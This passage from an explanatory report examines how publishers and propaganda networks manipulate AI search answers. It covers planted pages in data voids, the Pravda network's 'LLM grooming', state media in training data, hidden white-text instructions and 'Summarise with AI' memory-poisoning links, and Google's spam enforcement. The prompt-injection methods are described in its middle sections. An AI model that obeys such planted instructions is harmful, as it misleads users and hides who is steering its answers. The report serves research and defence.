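Guerra and colleagues, at New York University Abu Dhabi, tested how often this happens. They invented 56 false but harmless claims, spread over the five types of data void, and published one page about each. One claim, tied to the 2026 Singapore Airshow, was that small aircraft are always red. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. They collected all 504 answers (56 × 3 × 3) 25 days after the pages went online.

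The researchers varied how visible the host site was to search engines. Twenty pages went on a website more than six years old that other sites already linked to. Another 21 went on new sites at GitHub Pages, a hosting service, and the researchers submitted these pages to Google by hand. The last 15 went on new GitHub sites and were not submitted. The table gives the share of answers in which the planted content or a link to it appeared.

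| Host site | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established (high visibility) | 78% | 38% | 52% | 56% |
| New, submitted to Google (medium) | 14% | 43% | 30% | 29% |
| New, not submitted (low) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The rate was 31 per cent over all 504 answers and 42.3 per cent without the low-visibility pages. In a statistical model that accounts for the other factors, an established host had 17.5 times the average odds of success and a new, submitted site 3.4 times. These ratios are harder to interpret than the percentages because the low-visibility pages never appeared, which pulls the average far down.

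An established site helped a great deal with Gemini, which searches through Google, but not with ChatGPT. Each group of pages also covered different claims, and some claims did much better than others for reasons the researchers could not identify. The gap between the top two rows is therefore less certain than the gap between them and the bottom row. Submitting a page to Google takes little effort, so the practical barrier was low.

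GEO features had no detectable effect. In a preliminary study of ChatGPT on unrelated questions, Guerra and colleagues had found that pages with accurate technical terms, statistics and references were more likely to be retrieved and cited. They added these three features, an early summary and safety advice to 46 of the 56 pages, and none of the five to the other ten. The pages with the features did slightly worse, but the difference could easily be chance. The researchers could rule out a twofold effect on the odds of success, but cautioned that a much larger sample might reveal a smaller effect. A likely reason is that these features help a page compete with others, and a page in a data void has few competitors.

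Claims attached to breaking news did best. Conspiracy theories did worst, perhaps because the engines answer loaded questions more cautiously, though the study did not test this.

Of the 149 answers that cited or used planted content, only 40 (26.8 per cent) expressed any doubt about it, for instance by calling it unconfirmed. The other 109 were 22 per cent of all 504 answers. Sceptical questions raised the share expressing doubt to 41 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for neutral questions. But they barely reduced the share of answers that cited or used planted content, which fell from 31 to 28 per cent.

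All these figures apply only to people who have already heard the claim, because the questions contained the planted terms or premises, as in "Why are so many small aircraft painted all red?" Someone who asks what to see at an airshow would probably never come across the page. Guerra and colleagues also had no comparison group of well-covered subjects. They tied one page to the heavily reported Epstein case, and its content appeared in one of nine answers, but a single page cannot establish how much competition from other pages matters.

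### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, got a similar result with one page. He spent 20 minutes writing "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" for his personal website, ranking himself first and citing an invented championship in South Dakota. Within a day, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, while Anthropic's Claude was not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Germain told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that his site gets little traffic.

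The page was a self-promotional ranking, but unlike a list of the best travel bags, it had no competing pages. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's search trend data for the subject is a flat line, so hardly anyone had been searching for it. The test shows that the manipulation is possible, but not how often it would succeed.

Germain's own reporting then helped to fill the void. On 25 February a reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) posted an answer from Grok, xAI's chatbot, that called the page deliberately fake and described the experiment. This is weak evidence because it is one anonymous comment about an engine that was not reported to have been fooled. But it fits Golebiewski and boyd's recommendation to fill data voids with good material, because removing a bad page only leaves room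 for the next one.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. It only republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, in many languages. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, although The Decoder reports that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The project and others call this tactic "LLM grooming".

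A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, announced that the grooming was working. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten chatbots had repeated false stories from the network in 33 per cent of their answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less. On 22 April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions about Kremlin claims, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 per cent) supported a false claim, and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and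 for counting claims that the chatbots had flagged as disinformation.

Their case for data voids rests on which questions led chatbots to cite Pravda. Five questions came from NewsGuard, five were about details that only Pravda sites had reported, and three were about well-known claims that major news organisations had debunked. The NewsGuard questions produced 14 of the 34 Pravda citations, and the questions about details found only on Pravda sites produced the other 20. None of the 96 answers about well-known claims cited Pravda. If mass publication had influenced the chatbots generally, some of those answers should have cited it too.

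The pattern is clear, but it comes from 13 questions asked on one day, and nearly all the citations came from Copilot. The two explanations also conflict less than the dispute suggests. Data voids explain why an engine cites a poor source on one question and not on another. Mass publication helps to explain why that source is so often a Pravda site, because a network that translates everything it finds will cover many obscure subjects without targeting them. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on niche stories, but a network that can publish each page for almost nothing has little need to do so.

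Later audits suggest that Pravda is a small part of the problem. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) examined 300 answers about the war in Ukraine from four chatbots in five languages. Russian state media or sites linked to the Russian state appeared in 18 per cent of the answers, but only two links led to the Pravda network. The share was 11 per cent for neutral questions and 24 per cent for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view.

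The British think tank Demos tested another pro-Kremlin site, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which poses as a human rights organisation and is under EU sanctions. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that Demos took 50 claims from the site, including that Ukraine puts dead soldiers in meat products, and asked five companies' models about them. The models endorsed the site's material or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate in 16.6 per cent of answers, and rejected or debunked the claims in some way in 52 per cent. The questions closely followed what one site had published, so they probably led into data voids more often than ordinary questions would. OpenAI replied that its model in the test had been retired and had never powered the public ChatGPT.

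Counting links to known propaganda sites also misses part of propaganda's influence. *SWARM* (2026) collected 2,183 search results in nine languages and found that a blocklist of such sites missed most of the pages supporting Russian propaganda, because mainstream sites carry it as well. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that some Wikipedia articles, which AI search engines often cite, used Pravda sites as sources.

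### Retrieval or training

"Grooming" can mean getting a page into an engine's search results or into a model's training data. An AI company can block a site from its search results at once, but it cannot easily remove what a model has already learned.

Researchers can separate the two routes by asking the same model the same question with search on and off. If a false claim disappears when search is off, it came from retrieval; otherwise, the model learned it in training or made it up. A claim invented after the model's training ended can only have come from retrieval, as with Germain's championship, since his page was a day old. The best evidence on Pravda would come from training two otherwise identical models, one with its pages and one without, and questioning both with search off.

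Alyukov and colleagues used the chatbots' normal web interfaces and did not make such comparisons. Counting citations cannot rule out influence through training, because a model that has learned a false claim can repeat it without a link. Of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, only four used a Pravda link to do so. The other 17 may have drawn on other pages or on training data, or the models may have fabricated their support.

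*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers an example of evidence for the training route. In a large public training collection, 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language documents matched Chinese state-coordinated media, rising to 24 per cent for some documents that mention political leaders or institutions. The researchers then trained an open model further on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80 per cent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Commercial models also described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. That difference could have other causes, but the training experiment shows directly that such texts can change a model.

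There is much less evidence on Pravda. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, up from 37 a year earlier. A single release of the archive has about two billion pages, so 40,000 would be 0.002 per cent of a release. The share would be larger among pages on the subjects Pravda covers most, where it would also matter more.

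DFRLab's own tests do not fully support its statement that training data "has already been compromised". It got an open model from Meta to complete an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. It could not do the same with Pravda articles, because most of that network's pages are newer than the model. It also failed with a different Russian operation that had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive, so a model does not necessarily learn a text that has been archived. Developers can also filter out such pages. *TildeOpen LLM* describes a model whose makers removed the Pravda sites from its training data.

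So far, there is stronger evidence that Pravda has achieved its results through retrieval than through training. Data voids explain many of the cases in which retrieval fails.

### How common such questions are

None of these experiments measured how often people ask questions that lead into data voids. Golebiewski and boyd wrote that most such searches are rare. Alyukov and colleagues think users are unlikely to encounter Kremlin disinformation under normal conditions, because they would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards would then have to fail.

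The Abu Dhabi rate of 31 per cent therefore has to be multiplied by two unknown numbers, the share of questions that fall into a data void and the share of voids that a manipulator has filled. Suppose, for illustration, that these are 1 per cent and 10 per cent. Out of a million answers, 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.31 = 310 would contain planted material, about 220 of them without a warning. That would hardly affect the average quality of answers, but it could matter a great deal to someone asking about an obscure supplement or an unknown investment firm.

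The share is probably higher during breaking news, which can send many people into the same data void within hours. It is probably also higher for AI search engines, because they write their own sub-queries, and a narrow sub-query may lead into a data void even when the user's question was broad.

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* that state media supplied 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur web pages and 7.8 per cent of the Belarusian pages in a large training collection, compared with about 0.2 per cent of the English pages. When they had models retrieve a country's state media on territorial disputes, the models' answers shifted towards that country's claims.

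Publishers may create more data voids by blocking AI crawlers, which a publisher that wants its claims repeated has no reason to do. Among state and public media pages in English-language crawls, Li and colleagues found that the share from outlets under state editorial control rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. They attribute the latest jump to publishers opting out, since the number of pages from independent broadcasters fell several-fold while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. The exact figures depend on how outlets are classified, and a training collection is not the same as a search engine's index.

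Filling a data void with reliable material rarely pays. The newspaper's $600 article needs 20,000 visits to break even, and an obscure question is unlikely to bring that many. However, a publisher with a product to sell or a claim to spread may not need any visits.

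## Competition between publishers and hidden instructions to the model

A query such as "best carry-on bag" brings up pages from many companies, but an AI answer can recommend only a few products. Whatever one company gains by optimising comes mostly from its competitors, who can respond by optimising too.

### Why publishers optimise even when it leaves them worse off

Suppose two travel-bag makers each get 50 visits a day from an AI search engine. Optimising costs a company as much as 10 visits are worth and moves 20 visits from its competitor's page to its own. If both optimise, the shifts cancel out and each still pays the cost. The table shows each company's visits minus its costs, with company A's figure first.

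| | B does not optimise | B optimises |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not optimise** | 50, 50 | 30, 60 |
| **A optimises** | 60, 30 | 40, 40 |

Optimising gets A 60 instead of 50 if B does not optimise, and 40 instead of 30 if B does. A therefore does better by optimising whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 40, although both would have 50 if neither had optimised. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

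A company that optimises gains the shift minus the cost, here 20 − 10 = 10, whether or not its competitor also optimises. The dilemma therefore disappears when the cost exceeds the shift, because neither company has a reason to start. At a cost of 25, a company that optimises alone gets 70 − 25 = 45 instead of 50, and one that optimises alongside its competitor gets 25 instead of 30.

Language models have made rewriting very cheap, so companies have more reason to do it but waste less money on it. If optimising costs 1, both companies do it and each ends up with 49. Any harm from cheap optimisation must therefore come mostly from its effect on the answers.

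That effect falls on readers, whom the table leaves out. The competition costs the two companies 20 in total. If they spend the money on laboratory tests and clear specifications that are worth 30 to readers, the companies and readers together gain 10. If they spend it on persuasive wording that leads readers to worse bags, the readers' loss adds to the companies' 20. The companies' payoffs are the same in both cases, so they have no reason to choose the kind of optimisation that helps readers unless it costs less or shifts more visits.

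In C-SEO Bench, the gains from optimisation shrank as more competitors used the same method. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) found that when 80 per cent of competing pages were optimised, single rewriting methods did worse than the unoptimised baseline, even before counting their cost. Combining methods may delay the decline.

### Hidden instructions that favour one product

Competition can also reduce the total number of recommendations that publishers receive. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) showed this in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, using 50 web pages about invented cameras, books and news stories. Some pages contained hidden instructions, for instance in tiny white letters, that told the model to recommend only that page's product and not to mention the instruction. The researchers then asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity to search their site and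 recommend something.

Without an instruction, Bing recommended both of two comparable cameras every time. When a hidden instruction favoured one camera, Bing recommended it 2.5 times as often as the other. The favoured camera was already recommended every time, so the difference came entirely from Bing recommending the competitor less often. When an invented camera competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, a hidden instruction raised its recommendation rate from 34.0 to 59.4 per cent. The real cameras' rate was 57.9 per cent.

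Nestaas and colleagues next had four products compete and varied how many of their pages contained instructions. Adding an instruction raised a product's recommendation rate, however many competitors had already added one. But as more pages included instructions, every product's rate fell below its level when none did. Claude 3 Opus, which they used through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when several pages contained instructions. Publishers therefore face a prisoner's dilemma even if hidden instructions cost nothing, because they all lose recommendations when they all use them.

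The study found a similar pattern with plugins, which are outside tools that a chatbot can choose to call. Claude normally chose a neutral news plugin over those of individual news organisations. A manipulative description could make it choose one organisation's plugin, but when several plugins had such descriptions, Claude went back to the neutral one or chose none.

Hiding text in white letters comes from early SEO, where hidden keywords raised the score of the page that contained them. A hidden instruction can also change how a model treats other pages. In one test, researchers put an instruction on a news page to make Bing cite only a different, invented newspaper. This worked at most 25 per cent of the time, compared with 95 to 100 per cent for instructions on a product's own page. But in 80 per cent of the successful cases, Bing's answer did not mention the page with the instruction,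 so a company could plausibly deny involvement.

A weakness of these tests is that ordinary shoppers do not ask an engine to search one obscure website. The researchers therefore put an instruction on their laboratory's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and asked general questions about the laboratory. Three models on Perplexity repeated the planted claim in all 23 trials in which they read the page, and Bing conveyed it in all five of its trials. But the page already ranked high, and few other pages describe the laboratory. Martinez notes that such experiments show that pages interfere with one another after retrieval, but not what would happen on the open web once everyone had adapted.

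The success rates are also dated. The researchers warned the affected companies in March 2024 and released the paper that June, and Microsoft said it was adding protections. In the 2025 tests of AutoGEO, planted instructions helped a page less than rewriting did, but Kong and colleagues found that text tuned against a model could still sway several current engines. Protection against hidden commands therefore does not solve the whole problem. Nestaas and colleagues also found that some manipulation worked without one, for example when a page greeted the model and praised the product.

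### "Summarise with AI" links

Microsoft (2026) found that ordinary businesses were using a related method, which it calls "AI recommendation poisoning". A company puts a "Summarise with AI" button on its website that opens an AI assistant with a prefilled prompt. The prompt contains a request to summarise the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this in its notes about the user, it may favour the company in conversations weeks later. These notes are separate from model memory, which comes from training.

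Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies. The companies worked in 14 industries, including health, finance and law, and one sold security software. Some requests went beyond calling the company a trusted source and tried to store a whole advertisement, including product features. All the companies were real businesses rather than hackers or scammers. Many probably did not have to invent the method, since free tools provide ready-made buttons, advertised as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs".

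This is good evidence that legitimate companies are willing to manipulate AI assistants, but it does not show how many do. Microsoft did not say how many companies' links it had examined, and email traffic does not include buttons that people see only on websites. Microsoft also gave no success rate. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in its own assistant, Copilot. Microsoft sells security products that can search for such links, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

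The method may be attractive even if it rarely works. Suppose a button costs as much as one visit is worth and has a one-in-ten chance of bringing 20 extra visits. The expected gain is 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1 visit, so a company that cares only about visits would install it. The button is also harder to block than an instruction on a web page, because developers can train a model to ignore commands in the pages it reads, but here the command arrives as part of the user's own request.

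### When publishers might hold back

The two bag makers compete month after month, so each can punish the other for optimising. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, works out when the threat of punishment prevents manipulation. In the basic version, both publishers hold back until one manipulates the engine, and then both manipulate it forever.

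Let *R* be a publisher's monthly payoff when both hold back, *T* its payoff when it alone manipulates, and *Q* its payoff when both do. A discount factor δ between 0 and 1 describes how much the publisher values next month's profit compared with this month's. Holding back pays if

R ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ T + δQ ÷ (1 − δ)

The left side is the value of holding back forever. The right side is one month's gain from manipulating alone, followed by the lower payoff in every later month. The condition simplifies to

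δ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − Q)

With the numbers from the table, this is (60 − 50) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.5, so the bag makers can both hold back if each values next month's profit at least half as much as this month's. An established brand probably does, but a content farm that expects to lose its rankings within weeks may not. Hu finds that when publishers differ, the outcome depends on the most tempted one, which has the lowest costs, the highest chance of success or the least patience.

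Hu also allows for manipulation that sometimes fails. Two publishers share a market worth 1. Manipulation costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. If only one publisher succeeds, it takes the whole market. If both succeed, they share a market that has shrunk to a fraction β of its value because the answers have become worse. The condition for holding back becomes

δ ≥ (p − 2c) ÷ (p + (1 − β)p²)

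One might expect a lower success rate always to discourage manipulation, but that is not what the formula implies. Suppose manipulation costs 2 per cent of the market (c = 0.02) and the market keeps a fifth of its value when both publishers succeed (β = 0.2):

| Chance that manipulation succeeds | Lowest δ at which publishers hold back |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.56 |
| 40% | 0.68 |
| 10% | 0.56 |

Publishers with a δ of 0.6 refrain from manipulating the engine when manipulation succeeds 90 per cent of the time, but not when it succeeds 40 per cent of the time. A defence that lowered the success rate from 90 to 40 per cent would therefore lead them to start manipulating it. At 90 per cent, two publishers who both manipulate the engine will both succeed 81 per cent of the time and ruin the market, and the expected losses deter them from starting. At 40 per cent, both succeed only 16 per cent of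 the time, so manipulation by both does much less damage, while a publisher can still profit by manipulating alone. Lowering the rate further, to 10 per cent, makes them refrain again.

The model assumes that each publisher can see what the other has done, but hidden instructions are designed to go unseen. Hu acknowledges that holding back would be harder if publishers had to guess each other's actions from changes in rankings. A one-time cost also deters less than a recurring one, because later attempts are free, as they would be once a button is installed. Hu did not test the model on real publishers, and nobody knows their values of δ or β. The model is therefore more useful for showing why a partial defence can backfire than for predicting when one will.

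### Why the most relevant ranking can be the wrong one

Competition can harm readers even if every page is honest. Moshe Tennenholtz, Oren Kurland and their colleagues at the Technion in Israel study this problem under the name "competitive search".

Search engines traditionally follow the probability ranking principle, which puts the page most likely to be relevant first. Under mild assumptions this is the best order for a fixed collection of pages, but authors change their pages in response to rankings. *Competitive Search* (Kurland and Tennenholtz, 2022) gives the example of a page that covers two subjects, one common and one found on no other page. If the page ranks poorly for the common subject, its author may delete the material on the other to make the page more focused. People who search for the deleted subject then find nothing, even though the engine's relevance estimates were correct.

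An invented example shows how a less accurate ranking can help. Of 100 searches, 70 are about choosing a travel bag and 30 about repairing one. Two publishers write one page each. A page on a single subject fully satisfies people searching for that subject, while a page on both is 80 per cent as useful to either group. Each publisher earns whatever its page is worth to the people who see it ranked first, and equally relevant pages share the searches.

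Suppose the engine always puts the most relevant page first. If the first publisher has a guide to choosing a bag, the second can earn 35 with another such guide, 30 with a repair guide, or 0.8 × 30 = 24 with a page on both subjects. If the first has written anything else, a guide to choosing earns the second 70, again the best option. Both publishers therefore write guides to choosing and neither covers repairs, so readers get 70 out of a possible 100.

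The outcome changes if the engine puts a page on both subjects first in half the cases where a single-subject page would otherwise beat it. Against a guide to choosing, the broader page then earns 0.8 × (35 + 30) = 52, while a second guide would earn 35. Against another broad page, it earns 40, while a guide to choosing would earn 35. Both publishers therefore cover both subjects, and readers get 80 instead of 70.

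At first, however, the random rule is worse for readers. While one publisher still has a guide to choosing and the other has a broad page, readers get 87 under the random rule and would get 94 if the most relevant page always came first. An engine that tests a ranking on today's pages would therefore reject the random rule, even though it serves readers better later.

Ben Basat and colleagues had already proved a more general version of this result, as Kurland and Tennenholtz explain. They compared ranking rules by their "price of anarchy", the best possible total benefit divided by the total benefit in the worst stable outcome. In the example, this ratio falls from 100 ÷ 70 = 1.43 to 100 ÷ 80 = 1.25. Their proof assumes that the engine knows which pages are relevant and that publishers gain only when readers do. The second assumption fails for a company selling a bad bag, since it can gain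 when readers don't.

### Ranking competitions between students

In *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (2017), Raifer, Raiber and colleagues observed how people respond to a ranking formula they do not know. They had 52 students compete over 31 search queries for eight rounds, usually with five students to a query. Each student wrote texts of up to 150 words and earned course credit for ranking high. After every round, the students saw how all the texts on their query had ranked and could revise their own.

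Students who lost gradually made their texts more like the winner's, which was their best evidence of what the formula rewarded. Texts came to contain more of the query's words and more repetition. A program that did not know the formula could use the changes losing students made to predict whether their texts would win or lose the next round, and it was right for 87.8 per cent of them. Predicting that every text would lose would have been right 75.3 per cent of the time.

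The experiment isolates a process that needs no deception and breaks no spam rule, although students competing for grades with short texts are a poor substitute for companies with brands and links. Kurland and Tennenholtz warn that this process can also spread misinformation if a page with false claims happens to rank first and others imitate it.

Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking-Incentivized Document Manipulations for Multiple Queries*, describe later competitions in which students tried to rank for several queries at once. The students still imitated the winners, though somewhat less when they could use generative AI. In *Competitive Retrieval*, an earlier version of the work, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2024) warn of a potentially endless race in which the top results keep changing for reasons unrelated to what readers need. Such a race is not inevitable, since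 *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (2018) proved that in a different model, ranking by relevance always leads authors to a stable outcome, while some other rankings may not.

### Language models on both sides

Researchers can now replace the students with language models. *CSP* (2025) presents a simulator for such competitions, and *RLRF* (2025) reports that models trained on ranking feedback consistently beat models without that training. Publishers with such tools could adapt far faster than the students did. Kurland and Tennenholtz warned in 2022 that publishers without such tools would fall behind.

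In ordinary search, publishers aim at a fixed query. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) instead models publishers aiming at an AI answer made partly from their own pages. The answer is an average of the retrieved pages, mixed with the language model's prior knowledge. Publishers are rewarded for being close to the answer and penalised for moving away from what they originally wanted to write.

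For example, let a number from 0 to 1 describe how much a page about travel bags stresses durability over low weight. Three pages score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and the answer is their average, 0.5. The third publisher rewrites its page to score 0.55 so that it will be closest to the answer. But this lowers the average to 0.38, so the page at 0.4 is still the closest.

Dekel and colleagues prove that if only the closest page receives credit, there may be no stable outcome. In their simulations, publishers usually reached a stable outcome under a common rule that spreads credit more smoothly, but only a narrow family of rules guarantees one. Some stable rules left users and publishers with much less total benefit than unstable ones. The model measures how closely pages, answers and questions match, so it does not show whether the answers become more or less accurate.

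In *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026) simulated repeated rewriting by having AutoGEO rewrite shopping pages over five rounds, while the engine's instructions to its model included a warning about manipulated content. Unsupported claims and invented details accumulated, and both the pages and the answers ended up worse than they would have been without GEO. Earlier tests of AutoGEO, in which answers mostly stayed as useful as before, covered only one round of rewriting.

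Xu and colleagues also explain why an engine may not want to penalise optimisation heavily. If good pages tend to use the same style as manipulative ones, a penalty on that style removes useful sources too. In their model, the best penalty therefore weakens as quality and manipulation become more correlated, and eventually reaches zero.

They propose rewarding useful changes as well as penalising suspicious ones. A page about earphones gains credit for giving more prominence to battery life, weight and sweat resistance, but none for adding "industry-leading". This method beat the strongest alternative by an average of 12.1 percentage points on a combined score for resisting manipulation and keeping answers useful. It also gives publishers a reason to prefer optimisation that helps readers, which is missing from the two-company table. But the system only compares the new version of a page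 with the old one, so giving more prominence to a false battery life that was already there would also earn credit.

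## How search and AI companies police manipulation

On 15 May 2026 Google extended its definition of search spam to AI answers. The old definition, which Schwartz quotes alongside the new one in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*, covered techniques that deceive users or manipulate Google's systems into "ranking content highly". The new definition covers any such technique for getting content featured prominently, and its examples include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". According to Search Engine Roundtable, Google wanted to make clear that its spam policies apply to all of Search. Ticong (2026), in *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, links the change to a BBC investigation into how easily web pages can mislead AI answers.

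The broader wording matters because a planted comment can get a travel bag recommended without moving any page up the rankings.

### The GEO advice that Google rejects

The same day, Google published its guide to optimising for AI features. In it, Google lists five pieces of common GEO advice that site owners can ignore:

- creating llms.txt files or other special markup for AI systems
- breaking pages into small pieces, known as "chunking"
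- rewriting text specially for AI systems
- seeking "inauthentic mentions" on other sites
- concentrating on structured data

Google calls most of these unnecessary but does not forbid them. It says only that seeking inauthentic mentions is not "as helpful as it might seem", although planting them could well count as spam under the new definition. The only GEO practice the guide expressly links to a spam policy is creating a separate page for every likely sub-query to manipulate results.

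Independent evidence supports some of this advice. Chen and Koudas found no significant benefit from structured data when they compared pages on the same website. The advice on rewriting is more doubtful, because Kong and colleagues changed the wording of a product description and got Google's own Gemini to favour it over five others with the same specifications. Google also has an interest in telling publishers that manipulation fails, whether or not that is true.

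Instead of these methods, Google recommends "non-commodity" content, such as a first-hand account of buying a house without an inspection rather than a list of tips for first-time buyers. The bag maker could publish an analysis of which parts broke on returned bags. Such pages are good for readers, but they cost far more to produce than generated ones.

Google's guidance also makes AI-written pages more expensive for publishers who follow it. On 1 October Google added that it is "critical to manually factcheck and review all AI-generated content" before publication, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*. Suppose an editor earning $30 an hour spends five minutes checking a page that cost 12 cents to generate. The page now costs $2.62, and if each visit earns 3 cents, it needs 88 visits to break even instead of four. Google cannot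 see whether anyone checked a page, so a publisher who skips the check saves the money unless errors reveal that nobody checked the page.

### Spam updates in 2026

Besides manual actions, Google enforces its spam policies through automated systems that lower the rankings of sites they detect as spam. A spam update is a notable improvement to those systems. Core updates are broader changes to ranking and do not specifically target spam, though spam sites often fall in the rankings after them.

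Google's status dashboard lists four spam updates in 2026, which began on 24 March, 24 June, 18 August and 24 September. There were three in 2024 and one in 2025. The gaps between the 2026 updates shrank from 92 days to 55 and then to 37, which some consultants took as a sign that Google was speeding up its campaign, but more than ten weeks then passed without another update.

Google did not name the targets of these updates. It called the June release "a normal spam update", according to Search Engine Roundtable (2026). Google's *August 2026 spam update* (2026) records only when the rollout began and ended and that it applied everywhere. No new policy or explanation came with it, according to PPC Land's *Google's third spam update of 2026 hits every language and region* (2026). Google's own pages therefore do not show that any of the four updates acted against the manipulation of AI answers.

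Consultants have tried to work out Google's targets from the sites that lost visibility. GSQi's *Google’s August 2026 Spam Update* describes four such sites without naming them. One, on a subject where bad advice can do serious harm, had filled templates with AI-written text for many countries and lost its rankings for over 200,000 searches. Another had built a shop automatically from Amazon's product data and lost its rankings for more than 14,000. The third had 1.5 million pages in Google's index, about 85 per cent of them made from templates, and even its section of apparently genuine user contributions lost visibility. The fourth redirected visitors to riskier sites.

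Apart from the AI-written text, all four would have looked familiar to Google's spam team ten years ago. GSQi adds that such sites can also disappear from AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google's AI features draw on its ordinary index, so an update against ordinary spam can protect AI answers even if Google did not design it to do so.

Google warns that recovery may take months while its systems detect that a site now complies, and that a site cannot regain any advantage it had from spam links.

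### Self-promotional ranking pages

The best evidence of action against a GEO method concerns "best of" lists in which companies rank themselves first, and it predates the May rule. Ray's *Is Google Finally Cracking Down on Self-Promotional Listicles?* examines unnamed software companies whose visibility in Google fell sharply from mid-January 2026. The table covers the six for which she gives both the loss of visibility and the number of self-promotional lists.

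| Loss of visibility | Self-promotional lists | Pages in the same section | Lists as a share of the section |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 191 | about 30,000 | 0.6% |
| 43% | 228 | 2,780 | 8.2% |
| 42% | 76 | 1,980 | 3.8% |
| 38% | 267 | 2,790 | 9.6% |
| 34% | 340 | 7,700 | 4.4% |
| 29% | 10 | 1,700 | 0.6% |

The losses were concentrated in the blogs and guides that contained the lists, which fits Ray's suspicion that the lists were a cause. But the companies with the most lists did not lose the most, and the one with the largest loss had lists on less than 1% of its pages. Ray acknowledges that the companies also mass-produced pages, put "2026" on articles they had barely changed, and probably used a lot of AI-written text. Some sites with few such lists also lost heavily. She did not compare the companies that lost traffic with similar ones that published lists and lost nothing.

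Search Engine Land noted that Google had not confirmed any update behind the losses, and Google's dashboard shows no ranking update in January. By March, Ray had a list of about 30 similar sites, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Is Google Hitting Self-Promotional Listicles Hard Again?* (2026). The article also mentions the website builder Webflow, another analyst's example.

Google may have changed its AI answers separately. Ray collected AI Overviews for 100 questions about business software on three dates between April and June 2026. The overviews cited companies' self-promotional lists 323 times, and in 224 of those cases (69 per cent) did not recommend the company that wrote the list. Rijo reports that when Ray took a similar measurement in the autumn, the share was 83 per cent and overviews cited such lists 38 per cent less.

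A high share of companies could be missing from an overview's recommendations even without a penalty. If forty companies sell a type of software and an overview recommends eight, a company picked at random has an 80 per cent chance of being missing, even if Google ignores who wrote the lists. The fall in citations is stronger evidence, but Google has not confirmed the change, and Ray's consultancy sells help to companies that have lost visibility.

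ChatGPT's citations of lists fell by 30 per cent in January, but lists' share of its citations changed much less. On a fixed set of prompts, Seer Interactive found that this share fell from 17.2 per cent in December to 15.5 per cent in January, then rose to 16.7 per cent in early February. The series is too short to distinguish a policy from ordinary drift.

### More manual actions

Manual actions seem to have become more common in the autumn. *Is Google Issuing More Google Search Manual Action Penalties?* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes two consultants who had noticed an increase, Marie Haynes and Daniel Foley Carter. Carter says some penalised sites lose over 90 per cent of their traffic overnight. These are impressions from people whom penalised companies hire, and neither consultant separates penalties for manipulating AI answers from other penalties. eWeek's *Google's AI Search Crackdown Puts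 Australian Businesses and Regulators on Notice* called enforcement of the AI rule "opaque" soon after Google introduced it.

A core update followed on 10 November. *The Panda-Style Update Happened* (Taylor, 2026) compares it to Panda because sections built from templates lost visibility.

### Rules for the people who write the pages

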